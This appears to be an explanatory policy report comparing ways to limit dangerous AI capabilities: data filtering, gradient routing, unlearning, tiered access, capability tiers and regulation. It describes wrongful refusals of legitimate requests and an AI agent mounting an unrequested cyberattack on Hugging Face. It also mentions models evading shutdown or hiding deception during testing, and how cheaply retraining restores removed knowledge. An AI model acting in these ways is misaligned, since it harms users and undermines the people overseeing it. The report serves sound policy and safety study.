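
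The largest model trained with token filtering did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no measurable effect on more distant subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

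Developers of specialised biological models already filter their data voluntarily. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, left many viruses out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. It compares versions trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

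One of their tests was to predict how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. This is close to what a regulator would want, but most of the effect came from one family of viruses, and in two others the filter made almost no difference. An average can therefore hide a filter's failure on the virus a regulator is worried about.

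### How long the protection lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the material that was filtered out of its original training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not a very large amount of training.

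Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, and that restoring their own largest protein model took at most about $80. The cost rose with model size but started very low.

The computing cost does not include the data and skill required. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. That difficulty may be a better barrier than the computing cost, but it may not last, since others could copy the material once one group had assembled it.

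Filtering also does little to stop a model from using facts that somebody gives it. When given the relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well, so a model with a search engine could make up for some of what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search engine could find the passage too, in which case the model adds less. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a project whose hard part is understanding fifty papers and fitting them together.

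O'Brien, who led the pretraining work, has since said he worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. A forum question, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises a similar doubt about a newer method. A model that can keep learning after release, or work out missing facts from those it has, may not stay limited for long.

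Filtering training data gives more protection in a closed model than in an open-weight one. Users cannot retrain a closed model without the company's help, and somebody who tricks it into ignoring its instructions will find less dangerous knowledge to extract. In an open-weight model, filtering mainly stops people who lack the money, data or skill to train the model further. This offers little protection if one copy with the capability restored is enough to cause a catastrophe.

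### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filters miss some hazardous text and remove some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer can accept the loss of harmless documents or loosen the filter and let more dangerous text through.

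Gradient routing is another option. In ordinary training, each batch of text can change any of the model's parameters. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted which parameters each kind of text could change. If virology text changes only one part of the network, the developer can delete that part after training and should lose little else.

Cloud and colleagues' early language experiments were small. In one, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to handle stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed the ability better than filtering did. Through what they call absorption, a part of the network that has started to specialise in a subject also tends to take in what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

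Absorption is useful, but it makes the boundary hard to control. In another experiment, only the word "California" was routed to one place in a model, but the words most closely associated with that place afterwards also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". If virology behaved the same way, deleting it might also remove some knowledge of immunology.

Shilov and colleagues tried an improved version on biology. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they set aside 64 of 4,096 units and one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The biology articles could change only the parts set aside.

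The experiment compared gradient routing with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, so the model still learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. The strict filter removed those articles too, along with the useful chemistry in them. Gradient routing removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. But it slowed learning by as much as wasting 5 or 6% of the training compute would. If that held for a training run that cost $1 billion, the developer would lose $50 million to $60 million, which is enough to make a company hesitate but much less than a ban would cost.

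The method also worked well when many labels were missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the remaining parts of the model learned no more than they would have from 2% of that unlabelled text. But Spanish is an easy case because many of its words don't appear in English, whereas dangerous and harmless biology use mostly the same words.

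In the main follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network, a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each subject's modules can be switched on or off separately, one training run produces 16 versions of the model.

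Switching off a GRAM module removed the model's ability in that module's subject about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with very little loss in other subjects. GRAM needed one training run to produce the five versions compared, while filtering would have needed five, so GRAM used a fifth of the compute. The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

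GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. With a module switched off, the GRAM model predicted text on that module's subject as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Sixty per cent still seems high. Some of it is presumably general skill with English, which helps to predict text on any subject, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether the model could complete a real task in virology or hacking.

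Their test of durability was also mild. They tried to restore the missing subjects with about half a million tokens of further training, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

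GRAM could still matter for the debate over open models, because a company could delete the dangerous modules and release the rest. AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Amodei has called GRAM a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Open-model developers would probably much prefer this to a ban. But people could retrain the released model in the same way as a filtered one.

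### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering and gradient routing require a developer to plan ahead and train a new model. Unlearning starts from a finished model and adjusts its weights so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. Some versions scramble the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up, while keeping its activity on other subjects steady. Unlearning takes very little compute, and it is the only one of these methods a developer could apply to an existing model after discovering a danger.

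This kind of unlearning seems to work on ordinary tests. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, and found that circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. Neither method did much harm to general abilities.

The difference between unlearning and methods such as gradient routing and token filtering appears when somebody trains the model further. Shilov and colleagues found that a model altered by unlearning needed a seventh as much further training to regain its biology knowledge as one altered by gradient routing. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, unlearning was 13 times easier to undo than token filtering, and the gap widened with model size.

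Dangerous knowledge may return even without an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on harmless encyclopedia text, the effects of circuit breaking quickly wore off, but those of filtering did not. A company that trained an open model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

Filtering does not stop models from using dangerous facts from a passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, made them worse at this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two. The combination did best overall, but some of the attacks they tried still worked against it.

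| Method | Largest model tested | Loss of useful ability | How well removal lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 6.9 billion parameters | None seen in unrelated subjects | Withstands moderate retraining; fails when users supply the facts |
| Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | Slight loss in the nearest subject | Better than filtering documents |
| Gradient routing on Wikipedia | 254 million | Equivalent to 5 or 6% of training compute | About the same as strict filtering |
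| GRAM | 5 billion | Very little | About the same as filtering, in a mild test |
| Unlearning | 6.9 billion | Minor | Further training soon undoes it |

### Biology, cybersecurity and AI research

These results come mostly from biology and medicine, where dangerous knowledge is relatively easy to separate from useful knowledge. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is specialised, most of it comes from a small share of the training text, and most people never ask about it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to and still kept over 90% of their documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

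Some of the people who ask about hazardous topics are vaccine researchers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in fields like theirs share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. It proposes putting a special mark in front of hazardous sentences in the training text instead of filtering them out, so that developers can teach the model to refuse more selectively. This could spare scientists some frustration, but it gives up the main benefit of filtering, because the knowledge stays in the weights for anyone who can download them.

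Offensive cybersecurity skills are harder to separate from defensive ones. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, largely by the same steps an attacker would take. Sometimes a published fix gives an attacker enough information to exploit the flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, for example, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless lists knowledge of cyberattacks, as well as biological attacks, as something developers could limit through training data. GRAM's cybersecurity module gives only limited support for this, because it learned from academic papers while the rest of the model kept learning from a large collection of ordinary computer code. The experiment showed that the model became worse at predicting the text of security papers, but not that it became worse at breaking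 into computers, which depends heavily on reading code, trying things and noticing what happens. Removing those skills would also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers.

None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to do AI research, and it is hard to see how one would. AI research consists mainly of writing code, running experiments and interpreting statistics. Filtering machine learning papers out of the training data might slow a model down, but it would still program well, and somebody could give it the papers. The Lisp module is the closest test so far, but a rare programming language is much easier to isolate than AI research, which is one way of using all the common languages.

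Chen and colleagues suggest a narrower filter, which would remove papers that explain how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to do these things. It might reduce the ability, but the evidence on inclination is discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They think filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which can come from almost anywhere.

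Separating dangerous capabilities from useful ones works best against a small group that wants to make a biological weapon and worst against recursive self-improvement. Governments could not expect anyone to build a model that lacked the ability to do AI research, so they would probably have to restrict what developers do with the model. The proposed wait before models build their successors is one such restriction.

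### Separating users instead of abilities

Under tiered access, a company keeps the dangerous ability in its model but offers it only to some users. Tiered access suits cybersecurity better than filtering does, because it doesn't require separating offensive skills from defensive ones.

OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and a programme called Daybreak will gradually extend less restrictive safeguards to more users. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

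Most companies enforce such limits by training the model to refuse and by running classifiers that screen requests and answers. The model keeps the ability, so someone who gets past the safeguards can use all of it. GRAM would be harder to get around, since a company could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the company filters the model and gives trusted users a separate database of the missing knowledge. The model can use facts it never learned in training, which is usually a weakness of filtering but is useful here. This should work for virology, where the filtered model mostly lacks information, and less well for hacking, where it mostly lacks skill.

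These arrangements all depend on the company keeping control of the weights, so they do not help people who want open models, and academics would still need the company's permission. Tiered access also cannot restrain the company itself, which is the most important user for AI research. People may also be able to combine several permitted systems to do something that no single system would do alone.

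### Legitimate users who get refused

When attackers are rare, even a good classifier can refuse far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that one security request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a classifier refuses 95% of attackers' requests and 1% of all others. It would refuse about 105 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped. If the company had already approved the users who make 80% of the legitimate requests, and let those requests through, the figure would fall to 21. The remaining refusals would affect honest users who have not been approved, such as students, hobbyists and small firms. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts.

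Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to make refusal training and classifiers robust without making the model worse at harmless requests. Companies have their own reasons to limit wrongful refusals, since customers who get too many can switch to a competitor. A rule that binds every competitor would weaken that pressure.

Removing knowledge can also cause wrongful refusals. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token filtering refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other requests.

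Their explanation is that a filtered model can tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones but has trouble telling the unfamiliar ones apart. Their filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, for example. A developer who removed all of virology might then struggle to make the model refuse questions about weapons while still giving basic advice about flu. Medicine was only a stand-in for a dangerous subject, but the experiment's health questions were ones that ordinary people look up, such as what causes a red eye. A government that drew its forbidden category too broadly would keep the same people from getting answers.

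### Who would accept it

Companies have less reason to resist filtering training data than most other restrictions, because it takes little compute and leaves their main products nearly intact. Some already do it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in 2025. Getting companies to prove that they have filtered their data would be harder. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies reveal very little about their training data, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because of copyright concerns. Inspectors could test the finished model instead, but a model that does poorly on a test of dangerous capabilities may still have them.

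Improving a filter is also slow, because the only sure way to test it is to train a model on the filtered data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists expense, errors and slow feedback as the main drawbacks. A company with its own data centres can tolerate these much more easily than a university can.

Other objections concern who decides what knowledge to remove. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods for removing dangerous knowledge can also remove any knowledge that someone in power dislikes. A government could order companies to filter out information about a massacre as easily as information about a pathogen. It could also influence models developed elsewhere by tampering with public collections of text, and the developers might never notice.

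This could make filtering more acceptable to some governments and less acceptable to many researchers, for reasons unrelated to safety. A short public list of subjects to filter, limited to weapons that could kill large numbers of people, would address part of the objection. It would also confine filtering to the subjects where it has worked best so far.

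## Banning only certain combinations of abilities

Filtering can remove specific facts from a model, but it does much less to limit a general ability to plan and act. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes restricting abilities according to how they combine. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it is highly autonomous (acts independently), general (handles many kinds of task and adapts to new ones) and intelligent (does mental work well) all at once. People are so effective because they have all three properties, and a machine that had them too could replace people. An AI system that lacks one of them is more like a tool. For example, a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive.

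The full combination is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level and learn new ones efficiently, which no single person can do. Superintelligence would outperform all human experts combined.

### Tiers, caps and liability

In the appendices to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts AI systems into five tiers. A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system's risk stays below a set level.

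| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, proof of control, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
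| RT-4 | Above either cap on computation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the top tier bans systems outright, and it does so based on how much computation they use. Developers could legally build a system that was strong in all three properties if they could guarantee a limit on its risk. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide such guarantees, but so far they work only for simple properties of short programs, so RT-3 would amount to a ban for now.

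*How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, sets the caps at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. About 100,000 H100 chips could reach the second cap. GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, but newer models compute far more before they answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person.

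The training figure includes the computation that went into any larger model the system learned from, so a developer that reported honestly could not use distillation to get under the cap. In March 2025, every existing model was below the cap. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, released that July, is half the cap. If frontier training compute has kept doubling every six months, the largest models of 2026 may already exceed it.

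The United States would start by ordering a pause on training above the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. Chips in large clusters would later need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working, and a new international agency would oversee the caps.

Because regulation takes years, Aguirre wants to change liability first. Someone harmed by an AI system normally has to show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the system caused the harm. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would then divide it among themselves. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and judges could halt dangerous work before it hurt anyone. Aguirre accepts that liability alone cannot prevent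 a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

A company could return to ordinary liability through a safe harbour, a legal exemption for systems shown to be weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the company's safety case, so in doubtful cases the company would have to prove that its system qualified. This protects the public better than making a regulator prove that the system was highly capable, general and autonomous.

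One safe harbour looks too generous, though. A company could also qualify by keeping its computation below a limit, which Aguirre would set at no more than a tenth of the caps. Training Kimi K2.5 took less than a hundredth of the training cap. If the limit were a tenth of that cap, a similar model could escape strict liability however capable and autonomous it was, unless it had learned from a much larger one.

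### Three systems under the scheme

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shapes of proteins. Aguirre counts it as strong in intelligence because it performs at expert level, but it does only one kind of task and takes no action. It belongs in RT-1, so its developer could train it freely but might need a safety case to release it.

A coding agent writes programs, runs them and fixes its own mistakes, often for long periods without help, so it is highly autonomous. A good one also works at expert level. Its tier depends on its generality. An agent trained only to program would be in RT-2, but most leading coding agents run on general models that can also write a legal brief or plan a chemistry experiment, which would put them in RT-3.

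A general agent that could manage a company's purchasing, hire staff and negotiate contracts would be in RT-3 from the start.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| Coding agent trained only to program | Strong | Weak | Strong | RT-2 |
| Coding agent built on a general model | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |
| General autonomous agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3, or RT-4 above a cap |

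The scheme is weaker against deliberate misuse. MegaSyn, the program that listed 40,000 toxins, was narrow and did nothing by itself, so it would be in RT-1 at most. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This exception is sensible, but it means the three properties mainly measure the danger of losing control of AI, so governments would need another rule for weapons.

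### Who would accept a narrow ban

A ban on one combination should be easier to accept than a general halt because so much would stay legal. People could keep scientific models, self-driving cars, general assistants of roughly human ability, and very capable "oracles" that only answer questions. They could also connect these into larger systems, as long as people could follow and control what those systems did. Aguirre expects the AI industry to remain enormous, with companies spending their money on improving and specialising smaller models.

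Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer to find. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes a reply to Representative Yassamin Ansari's call for a ban on superintelligence. The man who wrote the reply said he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Under Aguirre's scheme, the man's doctors would still have tools like AlphaFold but not a machine that could run a research programme by itself, and nobody knows how much that would affect his chances of survival.

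The ban covers few kinds of system, but these are the systems leading companies most want to build. Aguirre points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded to develop AGI. He thinks companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human work, and they would earn much less from a tool that needs a person to work with it. A company that had borrowed heavily to build AGI would probably fight this ban almost as hard as a wider one.

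Some people inside these companies have doubts about the goal. In a November 2026 essay, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are, according to VOA. He wanted AI researchers to leave the "default path". But he runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, and his essay doesn't commit the company to anything.

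Governments also want the combination. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee on AI more advanced than any in existence, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee the job of planning how to adopt such systems and manage their risks, but doesn't define AGI. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), President Trump has since said that "whoever wins SI wins", using SI to mean AI.

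A presidential memorandum from June 2026 conflicts with Aguirre's chip controls. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it tells agencies to ensure that nobody can disable, without prior approval, an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Under Aguirre's scheme, a remote governor could disable such a system by withholding permission. The government could exempt military chips or insist on controlling them itself, but China would then have little reason to trust that the American military was obeying the cap.

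Governments can strongly resist even a narrow rule, as they have in talks on autonomous weapons. Many such weapons only find and attack targets, so they would fall well short of Aguirre's combination. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. On 21 November 2026 the 128 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed only to work towards a possibly non-binding accord by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

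Aguirre argues that AGI would take power from whoever built it, so it is in governments' own interest not to build it. He notes that no army has bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible. The comparison is weak because no government seems to believe such soldiers would win it a war. He also concedes that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted, so his plan needs the United States and China each to decide that they don't want AGI.

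Countries that could not build AGI anyway would lose less, and could get technical help if they joined. The ban would barely affect academics who work on narrow models. Developers of open models would have more reason to object, because Aguirre would not exempt them and would assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

### How a law could define the forbidden system

Some campaigners describe the AI they want to ban as anything that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a 2025 forum post by a corporate lawyer, explains why this would fail as law. If a court could apply the ban only after extinction, nobody would be left to enforce it. The post instead proposes banning specific abilities or conditions that come before the catastrophe.

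An outcome can be easy to measure but occur too late to trigger a useful restriction. Aguirre writes that a leaked contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earned OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. That definition might settle a commercial dispute, but the system would have been in use for years by the time it qualified.

Bills in Congress have tried to define superintelligence by what a system can do.

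| Text | What makes a system count | Must it be autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | It matches people in most tasks and could change itself in ways that might escape human control | Yes |
| Summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | It matches people across "a broad range" of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill as introduced | It surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | No |

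The first definition comes from the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require government testing of large models but not ban superintelligence. The definition is close to Aguirre's combination because it requires every listed trait. It also covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to have those traits, which would stop a developer from escaping the definition by leaving out one simple component. But it describes self-modification with words like "potentially" and "plausibly", which lawyers could argue over for years.

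*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, sets a much lower bar for superintelligence. A passive system that matched people at many tasks would count. The bill itself covers only systems that surpass people in most fields, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This difference in wording could decide whether products already on sale are legal.

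The bill also bans systems that show early signs of superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists these signs as evading shutdown commands, making unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction and recursive self-improvement. Inspectors could look for these abilities before a catastrophe, so this is the kind of test the lawyer wanted.

If a ban on AGI relies on a measurable test, companies have an incentive to stop just short of it. They could train a model with 99% of the permitted computation, or make an agent ask a person to click "approve" every hour and call it supervised. One company could sell a passive model while another sold the software that turned it into an agent. Joint liability would help in that case, since a victim could sue both companies. The forum post compares the problem to tax avoidance, in which companies legally do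 most of what a law was meant to prevent.

A vaguer rule would be harder to design around. Courts already decide whether a killing was murder or manslaughter without a numerical test, but the lawyer argues that society can survive mistakes in those cases. Prison sentences would give executives a reason to stay well away from an unclear line. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the Sanders-Casar bill carries sentences of up to 20 years.

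The lawyer's example of a precise rule is nuclear arms control, which uses quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures mostly guide inspectors and export officials, so having only 7 kilograms of plutonium does not automatically make a country compliant. They stay useful because physics fixes roughly how much material a bomb needs, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. The post suggests testing for abilities such as self-copying, acquiring resources or systematic deception. There is no unit for measuring these abilities, and a model that was good at deception might hide that ability during testing.

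Readers of the post disagreed about how much precision would help. The lawyer cited the American ban on assault weapons, which named particular models and limited the size of magazines, as an example of the detail a law needs. One reader replied that much of the ban, though precise, concerned how military a gun looked rather than how powerful it was, so more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

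This reader wanted the American and Chinese leaders to publish a list of forbidden steps, ban any route to superintelligence that the list missed, and threaten violators with military strikes. The lawyer doubted that such a ban would survive lobbying, because people who worked on the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI said that companies had weakened each draft. A catch-all ban might work between two governments that shared the same fear, since they could settle unclear cases themselves. It would work much less well in a national law that companies could challenge in court.

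Another reader would start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as researchers learned more. That would be safer than waiting for a perfect definition. But it would ban many harmless systems at first, and the lawyer expects governments to reject any ban that blocks too much useful progress.

### Whether the ban is still narrow

When Aguirre published the essay, he could describe the forbidden combination as something companies had not yet built. Critics now say it covers ordinary products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill's sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban.

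Aguirre's examples support a similar objection to his tiers. He counts GPT-4 as strong in generality and o3 as strong in intelligence. His test for autonomy covers any system that people can "easily" get to carry out long tasks without much supervision. People can do this with a general model by adding agent software. By these tests, a good agent built on o3 would probably have been in RT-3 in 2025.

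The agents of 2026 are more capable. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a general model and carried out a complex attack that nobody had asked for. The Sanders-Casar bill also lists unauthorised cyberattacks as a warning sign. If regulators applied either test strictly, companies would have to withdraw or limit many of their best products until they could guarantee that the products were safe. The ban would then affect millions of users, and much of the argument that it is acceptable would no longer hold.

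The reply is that breaking into a computer network is impressive, but full AGI would also have to do nearly everything else at expert level, including original research and running a company. In November 2026, Amodei proposed waiting before new models *help* build their successors, which suggests that people still do an important part of that work. Wang's essay likewise treats superintelligence as still to come. This evidence is limited, because both men run AI projects and have reasons to describe their current products as safe to sell. But neither the break-in nor the hacking tests show a system that can do all human intellectual work.

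The two sides are partly using different standards, both of which appear in Aguirre's essay. His definition of full AGI requires expert performance at roughly all intellectual tasks, while RT-3 requires it only across "a broad range" of them. The lower standard probably covers leading agents already. The higher one would leave them legal, but it would also permit a system only slightly worse than AGI, and the developer might exceed the limit before anyone had finished testing the system.

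Some campaigners would avoid this choice by halting development at the current level of capability. The lawyer found this proposal clearer than most because its wording resembled that of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but was unsure whether it was politically feasible. People could keep the products they use, but companies could not improve any general model, so the halt would be much closer to a full pause than to a narrow ban.

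Companies could keep most of their current agents legal by making them less autonomous, for example by limiting how long they work alone and which actions they can take without permission. This would be far easier than making a model less general or less intelligent. The limits would also be easy to reverse, so regulators would have to keep checking how companies and their customers used the agents.

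## Dividing the rules: by use, model, company or private regulator

A government can write separate rules for what people do with AI, for the models and for the companies that build them, instead of dividing the AI systems themselves by deleting dangerous modules or banning risky combinations. It can also hand much of the work of regulation to private regulators.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the usual debate as one between rules on uses and rules on models. People who want rules on uses say this leaves developers free to experiment. People who want rules on models say it puts the burden on developers and leaves everyone else free to use AI as they like. The paper would put less weight on both and regulate the largest developers as companies.

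### One cyberattack under different rules

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. Each kind of rule would apply to different people at a different time.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | How the criminal could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On uses | The criminal, and businesses that use AI for purposes listed in the law | When someone uses the AI | Hide, or attack from abroad |
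| On models | The developer of any model above a technical threshold | Training or release | Use a capable model below the threshold |
| On companies | Large developers, in all their AI work | All the time | Use a model from a small company |
| Private certification | Developers that volunteer | While they hold a certificate | Use a model from a developer that did not volunteer |

The attack is already a crime, so a rule on uses adds little unless it makes the criminal easier to catch, and it mostly takes effect after the damage is done. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer published by LawAI, points out that prevention matters more when a harm is fast or hard to reverse, and gives an attack on critical infrastructure as an example of a fast harm. Rules on uses also depend on somebody having chosen the use. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking it to, so it would have been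 unclear who had violated a law against using AI for hacking.

A rule on models could require the developer to test for hacking skills and add safeguards before release. A rule on companies could cover the same tests and also how the developer runs them. The Hugging Face breach began with the way a developer ran such tests.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to rules on models is that nobody has found a good way to decide which models they should cover. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But OpenAI's o1 models, released in late 2024, improved largely by reasoning for longer before they answered. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute almost certainly fell below the threshold.

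Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or repeat part of a training run after a crash. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on later training, 2 × 10^25 on generating data and 1 × 10^25 on repeated work. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 if only the first two count and 1.25 × 10^26 if all four do, so whether the model crosses SB 1047's threshold depends on the definition.

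Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as a model that keeps learning after release or one whose design another AI discovered. A legislature could settle all of these, but states might settle them differently. Regulators would also have to audit each developer's calculations, which would not improve safety.

Their alternative trigger is a company's annual spending on AI research or on compute, which would cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. The rules could then deal with things that have little to do with any one model, such as how a covered firm protects its algorithmic secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They could also apply during training, when dangerous abilities are likely to appear and are hardest to measure. The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be.

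This would be a real improvement for dangers that arise inside a large company, but it is weaker against models that are cheap to train. Training Kimi K2.5 would have taken roughly 3.2 million hours on an H100 running at half speed, or about $6.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The developer's research and failed experiments would have cost more, but a company could plausibly build such a model for far less than the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that Ball and Ramakrishnan associate with frontier systems.

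Companies could also move their research into a separate firm, so the law would have to count affiliates together. A revenue threshold would miss a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, while a spending threshold could cover it. SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer below either one is exempt from most of them.

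A spending trigger would be unlikely to affect universities. The largest developers might dislike it more than a rule on models, since it would open their whole AI business to inspection instead of one product. It would be hard to enforce against foreign developers except by threatening their access to the market.

### Whether rules on uses are easier to accept

American states have readily banned a few plainly harmful uses. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, nearly all of them prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material. But federal courts have blocked the election laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds.

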